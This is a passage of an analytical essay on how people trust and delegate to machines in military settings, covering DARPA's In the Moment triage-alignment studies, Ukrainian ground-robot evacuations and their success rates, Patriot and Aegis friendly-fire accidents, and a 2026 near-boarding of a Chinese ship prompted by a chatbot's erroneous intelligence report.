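Even if a robot identified every injury correctly, someone would still have to make choices such as whether to treat a wounded attacker before his victim. DARPA's In the Moment programme studies whether medics would delegate such choices to an AI that shares their priorities. DARPA (2022) planned to show triage professionals decisions made by a human, an AI matched to particular priorities and an unmatched AI, without revealing which was which, and to ask which decision-maker they would delegate to. DARPA (2023) put the contractor CACI in charge of the evaluation, while other firms built the AI systems.

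The evaluation team has since presented results. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, recruited 75 US military medical staff, mostly combat medics, and report on 64 of them. They first measured four attributes in each person:

- how far he ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation
- how far he favours his own unit
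- how much weight he gives his own safety
- whether he prefers to search for more casualties or stay with the ones he has.

Participants then saw and rated decisions by an AI matched to them, a mismatched one and a baseline AI. They trusted an AI more the closer its decisions were to their own, with a correlation of 0.22 when the decisions involved one attribute and 0.23 when they involved several, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust. Yet when participants had to choose between the matched AI and the baseline, they chose the matched one 85% of the time.

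The two results are compatible because someone who only slightly prefers one AI to the other will still choose it every time in a forced choice. The medics were also choosing between two AIs, and some may have preferred to decide for themselves, so the 85% doesn't mean that they were willing to hand over 85% of their decisions.

British medics took part in a similar trial in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. They included members of 16 Medical Regiment, according to ParaData, an archive of Britain's airborne forces. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, by the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, explains that researchers first measured the medics' priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. The medics then reviewed decisions by a "lead medic" whose priorities either matched or conflicted with their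 own, and decided whether they would trust that medic enough to delegate. They learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI.

Dstl gives no numbers, and UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* describes the analysis as continuing. Hiding the AI prevents the medics' opinions of machines from affecting their answers. But medics in the field will know that they are using software, and they may be less willing to delegate to it. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, a study of rapid triage decisions, physicians rated their trust in the software at a median of 4 out of 10. Some medics who would delegate to an unnamed colleague might therefore refuse to delegate to a machine that makes identical decisions, and patients could wait longer.

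### Shared priorities and correct assessments

The In the Moment results compare people's decisions with an AI's, whereas the Triage Challenge compares a robot's reports with injuries that the organisers already know. An AI could do very well in the first comparison and fail badly in the second. A medic might reasonably prefer a deputy who would make the same hard choices as he would, but that agreement is little evidence that the deputy can find a bleeding wound.

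*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) tests triage decisions separately from the ability to detect an injury through smoke or clothing. The AI reads a written scenario and picks from choices that reflect a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion. The correct choice is the one that fits the level the researchers have set, so a cautious answer can be correct on one run and wrong on the next.

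The programme responds that it is studying decisions without a single right answer. McVay and colleagues describe their aim as AI "beyond competence", which treats accurate assessment as a separate requirement. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) also starts from cases where experts disagree. If two casualties have comparable injuries and there is time to save only one, better sensors can't settle which one to treat, and it is reasonable for a medic to use their own priorities when choosing a person or system to decide for them.

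The reply is sound for those cases, but it applies to fewer cases than the attributes suggest. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. So when one casualty is in clearly greater danger, an army should correct a medic's preference for his own unit rather than copy it into a machine.

Shared priorities should count for more when they determine more of the decisions being delegated. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that anyone deciding whether to delegate should weigh an agent's values against its accuracy and the options open to it. They prove that delegating every possible decision requires almost perfect agreement on values, while delegating a particular kind of decision can make sense despite considerable disagreement if the agent is accurate enough.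 Their proofs assume ideally rational agents, which neither medics nor language models are, but a simple example leads to the same conclusion.

Suppose a medic delegates 100 choices between two casualties. In 90 of them one person is clearly in more danger, and the other ten depend on priorities. Machine A applies the medic's priorities and identifies the person in more danger in 80% of the clear cases. Machine B applies the opposite priorities but identifies that person in 95% of them. A will choose as the medic would want in 82 cases and B in about 86, so he should prefer B, even though he will object to all ten of its choices about priorities. If 30 of the choices depended on priorities, A would choose as he wanted in 86 cases and B in about 67. The two machines would do equally well if about 13 of the 100 choices depended on priorities.

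The trials can't show which side of that line a real disaster falls on, because the researchers built the scenarios around disputed priorities. The example also treats all mistakes as equally serious. Overlooking a haemorrhage may lead to a preventable death, while choosing the "wrong" one of two equally injured people still saves one life, so accuracy should count for more than the example implies.

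Medics may also check a machine's decisions less when those decisions are based on their own values. In a study reported in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, each expert filled in a questionnaire about their values, and a software agent used the answers to divide patients between the expert and itself. The experts could overrule that division and read the agent's explanations. All of them trusted the agent's decisions about the patients it kept, and one gave as a reason that they were based on his stated values. Two left patients with the agent without reading its explanations because reading them took too long. The use of their values may have been a good reason to accept the agent's priorities, but it did not show that the agent had assessed the patients' condition correctly.

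Results from studies of advice may not apply to full delegation. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people reading advice more often chose an adviser who shared their reasoning than one who shared their decisions. That preference disappeared when they considered the same advisers for more autonomous roles in other tasks. In the Moment is moving towards such roles. Its second phase, which began in April 2025, aims at "human-off-the-loop" delegation, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors. If that means that no medic reviews the machine's choices, a casualty wrongly given a yellow pin would have to wait until someone noticed that he was getting worse.

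## Ground robots in Ukraine: what the record of use shows

Ukraine's ground robots carry wounded people under fire, with no medic aboard to correct mistakes. Their use has produced a great deal of evidence that trials with actors cannot, but most of it comes from military units and manufacturers, which have good reasons to publicise successful rescues.

### The number of missions

Ukrainian forces recorded 31,398 supply and evacuation missions by ground robot in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026) gives the defence ministry's figures for each month, including 9,072 in March and 25,136 in August (seven fewer than in earlier reports). The total for the ten months is about 171,000 missions.

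UA.News attributed the figures up to August to the National Guard alone. The ministry attributes them to the Defence Forces as a whole, as does another UA.News article, *The Defense Forces' ground units carried out more than 30,000 missions*. The March figure of 9,072 supports the ministry's version. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that the whole military had carried out more than 9,000 missions that month, according to Defense News. If the National Guard had carried out all 9,072, the army would have carried out almost none, although dozens of its units already had robots.

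The series counts successful missions. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* explains that units log each one in Delta, a battlefield information system, and earn points for it. They can exchange the points for more drones and electronic-warfare equipment, according to Infobae's *Los drones terrestres ucranianos cumplieron en octubre 31.398 misiones en la guerra* (2026). Specialists at Brave1 verify the entries, which should discourage units from inventing missions, but a unit earns nothing if its robot hits a mine on the way out. More thorough logging may also account for part of the rise since January.

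Most of these missions deliver supplies. Kirichenko cites a BBC report from November 2025 that robots were delivering up to 90% of supplies to front-line positions around Pokrovsk. By contrast, Colonel Ihor Plis of Ukraine's Medical Forces Command estimates in Glavcom's *Яку частку медичних евакуацій на фронті забезпечують роботи?* that robots carry out 0.25–0.3% of medical evacuations at the front. The total he uses includes evacuations by car, quad bike or stretcher. The robots' share is probably much higher at positions that no crewed vehicle can reach, though nobody has published a figure for those.

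### One evacuation, from request to handover

Andrii, an officer with the call sign "Mathematician", described a late-autumn evacuation by the National Guard's Khartiia Brigade to journalists in an article carried by Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site. A soldier with a broken foot, a hundred metres from the enemy, whispered his coordinates into a radio. A pickup truck could get no closer to him than four kilometres.

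Even asking for help was risky, because Russian troops listen to Ukrainian radio traffic and send drones as soon as they hear the word "evacuation", according to a medic interviewed in The Kyiv Independent's *In Ukraine’s drone-dominated battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive*.

The soldier's commander decided to send a robot, with the soldier's consent. Being asked for consent is a casualty's clearest chance to refuse, but he may have no other way to be evacuated. Khartiia used robots for evacuation only when nothing else would work. Some units rule out robot evacuation for all their wounded. The 68th Jaeger Brigade did so in 2025 because its homemade machines moved at walking pace and had no proper suspension.

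A casualty who agrees may still wait several days for a robot. Plis said that robots travel mainly at night or at dawn, and that many carry ammunition and water forward before bringing a casualty back, which complicates the robots' legal protection. Officers told The Kyiv Independent that commanders often cannot know when an evacuation will be possible, but that many keep promising "soon". After three days of such promises, a casualty has reason to doubt the next message, even if the robot works well.

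The unit plans the route and any manoeuvres to distract the enemy. In Glavcom's *Евакуація поранених*, Serhii Tolkachov, deputy commander of the Medical Forces, says that a longer, safer route can be better than a short one that is too risky. A casualty who knows the area might think that a robot taking the longer route is going the wrong way. He can describe the ground around him by radio, but he can't see the rest of the route.

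An aerial drone often films the trip. Mezha reports that one usually accompanies the Maul, a fast robot with an armoured capsule that the First Separate Medical Battalion designed for evacuation. On some robots, the operator can steer using only the drone's video. The drone gives the operator a wider view than a camera near the ground, but the casualty may not know whose drone is above him.

A robot's arrival can also put a soldier in danger. Dagens, a Danish news site, retells how a wounded soldier with the call sign Positive was sheltering near Kostiantynivka with two Russian prisoners. A robot brought them supplies, but Russian forces noticed it and attacked with artillery and drones. One prisoner died and the robot lost the use of a wheel. It took a second robot and an evacuation team to get Positive out. A soldier who asks a robot to keep away from his dugout may therefore be judging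 the danger correctly.

### Loading and the journey

Loading a casualty onto a robot usually requires someone who can still stand. In Khartiia's case, the soldier's comrades lifted him onto the platform and secured him while others kept firing. Soldiers of the 128th Heavy Mechanised Brigade described another evacuation to Радіо Свобода, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, in which a robot collected two casualties and one helped the other aboard. If the more seriously wounded man had been alone, he might not have been able to get onto the robot, even though it had reached him safely.

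Oleksandr, who commands a robot section in the 128th, now teaches recruits how to load a casualty. His team, working with the brigade's medics, lets the recruits practise with the machines on training grounds. He says frightened soldiers coming out of cover have often broken antennas and other equipment. The antenna receives the operator's commands, so a soldier who grabs it while climbing aboard may leave himself stranded. These soldiers were trying to use the robots, so the damage is not a sign of distrust. Oleksandr blames fear and adrenaline. Practice seems a sensible remedy, although he gives no figures for breakages before and after the training.

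Open evacuation robots let casualties see more and get off more easily than closed ones, but protect them less. Andrii Kushnerov, a robot platoon commander quoted in LB.ua's *Evacuating wounded from kill zone* (2026), compares the Maul and the Termit. The Maul's closed capsule protects against shrapnel, but the person inside can't watch the sky and may struggle to get out. On the Termit, a slower tracked robot, the casualty lies in an open cradle under a ballistic blanket and can climb off if necessary. According to Plis, casualties on open robots sometimes have to shoot at drones themselves.

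Euromaidan Press' *This Ukrainian 344-kg armored capsule keeps wounded soldier in constant contact* describes the Murakha CaseEvak, a new capsule with two-way audio, a camera pointed at the casualty and a door the casualty can open from inside. These are the manufacturer's claims. If the audio works under jamming, the casualty can ask why the robot has stopped, and the operator can learn if the casualty is getting worse.

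Nobody aboard the robot can treat the wounded man, however. A coordinator at the Hospitallers, a volunteer medical battalion, told Glavcom that a man who rides for hours with a tourniquet high on his thigh may lose the whole leg. Medics in an armoured ambulance could loosen or move the tourniquet.

In the Pokrovsk sector, a robot operated by the National Guard's Spartan Brigade took equipment to the front and returned with two wounded soldiers, according to Dagens, which relays a report by the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform. The operators spent about seven hours on the whole mission, steering through mud and possible minefields while watching for Russian attack drones. The wounded men did not choose the route or the stops, and getting off would have left them in the open.

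Losing the connection to the robot is worse. Oleksandr Yabchanka, who heads robotics in the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, described to Mezha a drone that stops in a field with an unconscious person aboard: "It's no longer a drone, it's a coffin." An unconscious passenger cannot refuse anything, and even someone who is awake cannot restore the connection. Khartiia's robot had a less serious problem when its wheel got stuck in a hole on the last stretch. The crew feared that the soldier would be left alone in an open field, but the robot eventually freed itself.

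The casualty then has to change vehicles. A pickup truck was to take Khartiia's soldier to a stabilisation point, where medics prepare casualties for hospital. Doctors saved his leg. In the Pokrovsk mission, an armoured vehicle met the robot at an agreed place. After the handover, people can treat the casualty and talk to him if an ambulance is available. The head of the Khartiia corps' medical service, quoted by LB.ua, said it had only a fifth of the armoured medical vehicles it needed for this stage.

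### The rescue near Lyman

On 25 April 2026, a ground robot reached a 77-year-old woman who had been walking for hours in the grey zone between Ukrainian and Russian positions near Lyman. Defense News reports that she had passed the bodies of neighbours and that Russian forces had destroyed the house where she had lived for 53 years. The robot had a blanket on which an operator had hand-painted "Grandma, get on!" She got on, and the robot carried her out while a reconnaissance drone monitored from above.

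Soldiers in the Third Army Corps and its Cerberus robot unit ran the rescue. They chose the words, steered the robot and could see the surrounding area from the air. When the woman followed the instruction on the blanket, she was doing what these soldiers wanted, just as the volunteers at Georgia Tech were unknowingly obeying a hidden researcher. But the soldiers worded their message as one person speaking to another, while the sign on the Georgia Tech robot only described the robot's job.

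It is unclear how much the blanket persuaded her. She was exhausted and on a dangerous road, so she may have preferred a ride to walking, whoever had sent the robot. She may also have recognised it as Ukrainian. The published account comes from the soldiers, so it can't show whether she thought someone was watching her or whether she would have boarded the robot without the blanket. The words were also weak proof of who had sent the robot, because anyone could have painted them. Unlike the call sign in Oleksandr's rescue, they contained nothing that only a friend would know.

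She was still right to get on, given that the soldiers' reconnaissance showed so many Russian drones in the air that a conventional evacuation was impossible. She could not check that, so she was relying on information held by people she couldn't see.

### A supply trip that mostly drove itself

In the Lyman rescue, people controlled the robot throughout. The Lava regiment's trip in the Kharkiv sector is the best-documented case of a Ukrainian robot doing most of its own driving. Zaxid.net's *Полк «Лава» вперше випробував наземного робота зі ШІ* (2026) dates the regiment's announcement to 28 October. By November, outlets were describing the trip as nearly 20 kilometres with no operator, leaving out the 1.4 kilometres that the operator drove.

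In OBOZ.UA's *Майже 20 км без оператора*, the regiment's soldiers say that the software lets operators concentrate on external threats, such as mines and ambushes by attack drones, instead of driving. The scan that the robot followed could not include mines laid afterwards, so an operator watching for new mines has evidence that the software lacks. This benefit would shrink if the same operator had to supervise several robots.

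Interfax-Ukraine's *"Лава" вперше в історії провела успішну місію НРК* reports that steering a robot by hand takes hours of concentration, and that one mistake can ruin the mission. A company called Apex AI is developing software that should make robots less dependent on a constant satellite link. That would help casualties, since a robot that can keep driving after the link fails is less likely to strand someone in a field.

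Scanning the route beforehand takes time and may draw attention to the road, and shelling can change the ground before the casualty travels. The head of Tencore, which makes the Termit, told Mezha in 2025 that a robot with an automatic return function might be unable to go back the way it came. If a casualty must leave at once from a position no robot has visited, a remote operator with a good link may still drive better than an autonomous system.

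The accounts don't explain why the operator took over for those 1.4 kilometres. It might have been a planned handover at a difficult place, a software failure or a precaution by an operator who didn't trust the system. These reasons would have very different implications for how far to rely on it. One successful trip also isn't enough to show how reliable the system is.

The unit itself claims that this was the first mission of its kind in the world. Armies don't publish all their operations, so outsiders can hardly check this. More limited automation was already available. The developer of the Vepr, a tracked robot that more than 20 Ukrainian units were using in 2025, said it could return by GPS. The Lava trip carried supplies, and the regiment describes evacuation as the next stage.

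### The failures behind published rescues

One unit, the First Separate Medical Battalion, has published how often its evacuations with the Maul ground robot succeed. It counts every trip made at another unit's request as a mission, and a mission as a success only if the casualty reaches the next stage of care. By that measure, 51.9% of missions succeeded, according to LB.ua's *У Першому медбаті розкрили статистику евакуацій НРК Мауль* (2026). The robot was destroyed with a casualty aboard in 4.6% of missions.

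The battalion says that the robot came back empty in half of the failed missions and was lost before loading in the other half. That split leaves out the 4.6% of missions in which the robot was lost with someone aboard. The figures add up if the halves refer only to the remaining failures. On that reading, out of 100 missions, about 52 delivered a casualty, 22 came back empty, 22 lost the robot before loading and nearly five lost it with someone aboard. Assuming one casualty per successful mission, the Maul would then bring out about two casualties for each robot lost, close to the battalion's own average of 1.92.

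A casualty waiting for a Maul has a roughly even chance that a given mission will get him out. Once he is aboard, his chances are much better, since about 52 of 57 loaded missions (92%) delivered their casualty. In the others, the destruction of the robot did not necessarily kill him. UNN's *The Ukrainian MAUL evacuation robot managed to evacuate a wounded soldier* describes a Maul that lost a wheel to a mine and took a direct hit from a drone, but still delivered a soldier who had been stranded for 33 days.

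Other units may do worse than this battalion. The Maul averages 30–40 km/h during evacuations, but Ihor Lutsenko, a soldier and critic of robot evacuation, says ground robots usually travel at no more than 7–10 km/h. The battalion also helped design the Maul and does not disclose the exact number of missions, saying only that there were hundreds.

Announcements usually leave out far more. In 24 Канал's *Броньована капсула та швидкість 90 км/год*, the Maul's manufacturer says the robot helped save more than 200 people in a year. If the battalion's rates applied, 200 rescues would have involved about 185 failed missions and 100 lost robots, and about 18 of the failures would have destroyed a robot with a casualty aboard. The special-operations unit Artan reported rescuing 45 soldiers and delivering 41 tonnes in the summer of 2026, but London Loves Business notes that the unit did not say how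 many robots it used or how many journeys they made.

One successful rescue can also involve many failures. ArmyInform's *Rescuing a soldier on the 11th attempt* (2026) describes a 64-kilometre route to a soldier behind enemy positions. His brigade had failed eight times before the medical battalion joined. Euromaidan Press published the headline *Four ground robots for one evacuation* (Murdoch, 2026), and Plis knew of a unit that lost five robots in a row on a single mission. A log of successful missions would contain at most one entry for each of these rescues, and none if the casualty never got out.

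Nobody has published a measurement of trust among the people using these robots. To learn whether casualties trust the robots too little, researchers would need to know how many people were offered evacuation by robot, how many refused, and what happened to those who accepted and those who refused. They would also need to ask survivors what they believed about the robot and its operator at the time, though these interviews would leave out people who trusted a robot and died aboard.

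### People who go out after a robot

When a robot evacuation fails, people may have to face the danger the robot was meant to spare them. In August 2026, two wounded soldiers were strapped to a robot on an open road while a Russian drone hunted it. Vladyslav Polskyi, a company commander, told LB.ua that dawn was breaking and a second robot would have taken too long. He drove out in a pickup truck without body armour or electronic protection and brought them back. He could step in when the robot failed because he was close enough, but most operators are too far away to do so.

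Soldiers also risk their lives to recover the machines. The Combat Hawks battalion of the 25th Airborne Brigade released footage of its men retrieving disabled robots near Pokrovsk. The brigade called ground robots "our brothers-in-arms on the battlefield" and, according to Dagens, promised not to leave them in the grey zone because they "still have missions to complete and more lives to save".

The language sounds like attachment, but the second reason is practical. A repaired robot might bring out more casualties or save soldiers from carrying supplies. In 2025, Tencore's director put the price of a robot at $12,000–15,000 and compared it with the far larger sum of 15 million hryvnias for a soldier's life. On money alone, recovering a robot would not be worth even a fairly small chance of losing a soldier. The footage and slogan can't show whether the soldiers felt loyal to the machines,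 needed them badly or were following orders.

### The alternatives to a robot

Lutsenko argues that today's robots are suitable only for collecting the dead, and that people use them for the wounded out of desperation. Tetiana Chornovol, another soldier, says in RBC-Ukraine's *НРК стають жертвами дронів, потрібна броня* (2026) that the robots are so slow that evacuations often end tragically. Both want more armoured vehicles. Neither gives a failure rate for robots or for crewed vehicles on the same roads, and comparing the two matters more than knowing how often robots fail.

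Crewed rescue can be extremely dangerous. Yabchanka says carrying one casualty takes four to six people, who together make a tempting target. The Kyiv Independent reports that vehicles sometimes can't get within 10 to 20 kilometres of the most forward positions, and that some wounded wait more than a month. In ArmyInform's *We need armored evacuation* (2025), a doctor from the 10th Mountain Assault Brigade says evacuation takes one to three days on average, partly because there are too few specialised vehicles.

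The Maul figures are the strongest argument for using robots. About 26 robots were lost in 100 missions, with no crew aboard. If crewed vehicles had been lost at the same rate, each carrying a driver and a medic, more than 50 rescuers would have been aboard the lost vehicles. This is not an estimate of lives saved, because armoured vehicles might survive more often. But it shows why sending a robot can still be the right choice when it fails nearly half the time.

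Tolkachov says that armoured ambulances with medics remain the first choice when conditions are favourable and the risk is acceptable. Glavcom's *Чи врятує робот пораненого?* (2026) suggests using both, with the robot crossing the most dangerous stretch and an armoured ambulance meeting it. The article promotes a particular ambulance, but the Pokrovsk mission worked in the same way.

Aerial drones may become another way to evacuate the wounded. Lutsenko said in September that no aerial drone had yet done so. A month later, Newdick (2026), in *Aerial Drones Appear To Be Picking Up Wounded Off The Battlefield*, reported on footage that seemed to show a six-rotor drone lifting a wounded soldier.

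Where none of these is available, a commander has to choose between risking other soldiers and leaving someone behind. Serhii Volkov, who commands a robot company in the 110th Mechanised Brigade, told Радіо Свобода that deciding whether to send two or three men for one casualty can be a "cynical, unfair choice". One of his company's robots once brought out eight wounded soldiers in one night, four at a time, under cover of thick fog.

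## Military accidents and near misses in which people misjudged a machine

Ukrainian units publicise their rescues and mostly leave out their failures. Few rescue-robot failures have had a public investigation to establish who knew what, so the best-documented cases of people misjudging military machines come from air defence and, more recently, intelligence work. Like the operator in the invented evacuation, an air-defence crew sees the outside world on a screen after software has interpreted it, may have a poor connection to everyone else, and has little time.

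### A descending Tornado, March 2003

The US Army originally intended its Patriot missile system to defend against aircraft, but since 1991 has used it mainly against ballistic missiles. At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base there, killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry by a Royal Air Force (RAF) board, which had access to the wreckage, the flight recorder and witness statements from both countries.

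The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the radar picked up the Tornado, which had just begun its descent. A symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal, coming straight at them. Patriot's control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review, so the crew started from a conclusion rather than the raw evidence. The system then sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed.

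Patriot's software already used the lack of an IFF reply to identify hostile missiles, so the missing reply was not the second piece of evidence it appeared to be. The crew was checking the label against something that had helped produce it, like an operator who compares a route with the scan it was based on.

The board found failures well beyond the control station:

| Where the failure lay | What the board found |
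|---|---|
| Patriot's software | Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado |
| The Tornado's equipment | The IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning |
| The missile crew | If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed |
| Training and rules | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little practice at spotting false alarms |
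| Communications | The battery's own equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace |
| Airspace planning | Procedures for returning aircraft did not allow for the Patriot batteries' positions, and instructions for flying without IFF were misleading |

The battery also had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributing factor, but the codes would have made no difference if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set.

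The American investigation found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004). The investigation attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty IFF. The British board also accepted that fault, but five of the eight contributing factors it listed concerned Patriot's software, rules, crews or procedures. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says that automation and the speed of the automated action were probably enough on their own to cause the accident. That claim is too strong, because the board concluded that a working encrypted IFF reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot.

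The crew's decision is hard to call overtrust, given what they knew. If the label had been right, hesitating could have killed them. They had no contrary evidence to set aside, so this was not deference in the strict sense. The people who chose the software's criteria had more time and better information. They could have asked which anti-radiation missiles Iraq was likely to have, and the board thought they should have narrowed the criteria to match.

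### A second aircraft, and the odds against the crews

After the Tornado was lost, the Army introduced safety measures intended to put people firmly in control, according to Breaking Defense. Patriot then shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, that the system had misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile.

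Responsibility for this accident is harder to divide between the machine and the crew. The software's classification was wrong, and the new measures did not prevent the shot. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, warned that investigators often lacked the data to determine exactly what had failed in these incidents. The board also described a third case, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system.

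US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the war's main combat phase. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. A system that detected all nine missiles and misclassified only one friendly flight in 20,500 (an accuracy above 99.99% on friendly flights) would still be wrong in nearly one in five of its alarms.

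The number of real missiles explains the difference. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had shot at all of them, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of engagements. The Defense Science Board similarly said that Patriot's largely automatic procedure, with operators who trusted the software, would be necessary under heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. Crews needed to trust Patriot less in this war than in the one it was designed for.

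None of the 11 engagements involved a real anti-radiation missile. A crew that had seen Patriot identify ballistic missiles correctly would therefore have had little reason to extend that trust to the symbol that marked the Tornado, which is another example of Lee and See's specificity. However, nobody could have known the final count on the night of the accident.

### What the Army had taught its crews

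Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's team how the service had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable. He worried about operators' lack of vigilance and what he called their "absolute trust in automation".

Hawley traced the problem to decisions made years earlier. As engineers automated more of Patriot's work, operators gradually went from running the system to supervising it. Nobody paid much attention to which tasks were left to people, or whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers never fully fixed the fault and trainers did not teach crews about it. Patriot's apparent success against Scud missiles in 1991 also encouraged a belief that it would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

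Training consisted largely of drills. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft "have atrophied". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. Its own board of inquiry, quoted by Hawley, called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". The RAF board described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained. Both descriptions can be true, because a crew can be fully trained to a standard that doesn't cover false alarms.

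Patriot's operators had good reasons to trust the machine and few chances to learn when they shouldn't. Hawley warned against blaming them too much, since they had done what the Army taught them to do.

### Patriot and Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compared the US Army's use of Patriot with the US Navy's use of Aegis, a similar system on ships. Both systems can identify a threat and leave a person to fire, or fire by themselves unless a person intervenes. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to respond. The Navy preferred to have people decide. Several qualified sailors would work on identifying an aircraft, and they could do so manually even when Aegis was in an automatic mode.

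In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified aircraft, so having a human in the loop did not provide effective oversight. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, Hawley argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

The services differed less when time was short. A 1991 Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues cite warned sailors that IFF equipment could malfunction, and advised them to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply. But if there was too little time and no correct reply, they were to assume it was an enemy. Sailors following this rule might have shot down the Tornado too.

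The comparison also can't show which approach is safer. It covers only a few accidents in different wars, and the Navy's best-known accident was much deadlier than either of the Army's.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

In July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was one of the first to carry the Aegis combat system.

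The official inquiry found that the ship's system held correct data. It tracked the airliner climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft, which made it look like an attacker. Kahn and colleagues describe the pressures on the crew. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, a year earlier.

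Kahn and colleagues present the accident as a case in which bias against automation caused harm. This interpretation is doubtful. The crew relied on the system's data less than it deserved, which counts as undertrust in behaviour. But a person must take in a reading before distrusting it, and the crew does not seem to have recognised what the system was showing. They may have expected an attack so strongly that they misread the data. Telling them to trust Aegis more might not have helped, because they may have believed they were already reporting what it showed.

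In automatic mode, Aegis fires at whatever meets the conditions that people have set. Whether it would have fired on the airliner depends on those conditions as well as on the altitude data, so correct tracking does not prove that Aegis should have made the decision itself.

*Machine Failing* (2024) offers another explanation for the Vincennes and 2003 Patriot accidents, two of its four case studies. It argues that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. A Patriot failure in 1991 illustrates the argument. The computer tracked incoming missiles less precisely after running for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to leave the computer running that long.

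*Machine Failing* argues that this was not a "normal" accident, which some theorists consider unavoidable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly, because people understood the cause and had a remedy. It also argues that a better Army culture probably would not have prevented the accident, because the main problem was the distance between the Army's users and its software contractors.

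For 2003, the evidence supports both a software and an organisational explanation. The software made classification errors in testing, and the military failed to teach crews about them. Separating the two explanations would require knowing whether well-informed crews made fewer mistakes with the same software.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

On 26 September 1983, five years before the Vincennes accident, the Soviet early-warning system signalled that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the satellites' sensors.

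Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would not begin with only five missiles. Unlike the IFF check on the Tornado, this evidence had not gone into the machine's conclusion, so he could weigh the alarm against it, although by his own later account he was not certain. His refusal shows the value of knowing what a real attack would probably look like, but not that officers should generally ignore warnings.

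### A chatbot and a Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, American officers nearly acted on a chatbot's mistake without knowing that a chatbot was involved, whereas the Patriot crews knew that a machine had labelled the aircraft. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report that circulated during the war with Iran claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

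According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which retells CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

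Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that four of CNN's sources said the military had moved towards intercepting the ship, and two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. Aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that AI had helped produce it and found the mistake. One source said the report "almost started a war".

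The machine made the false identification, and the analyst failed to catch it. The published accounts don't show whether the analyst tried to check the answer or had the means to. The second use of AI made the chatbot's answer look like ordinary intelligence, so the officers who received the report had no obvious reason to examine it as machine output. They trusted the reporting system, much as the medic in the invented evacuation trusts a status line without knowing how old the scan behind it is.

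The Pentagon had also created organisational pressure by launching a strategy in January to spread AI rapidly through the department. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* reports that more than 1.3 million personnel used the department's generative AI platform within five months. One source said that AI lets people reach a bad idea faster. Different parts of the government had different systems and safety rules, and officials told CNN that there was no single standard for checking AI output.

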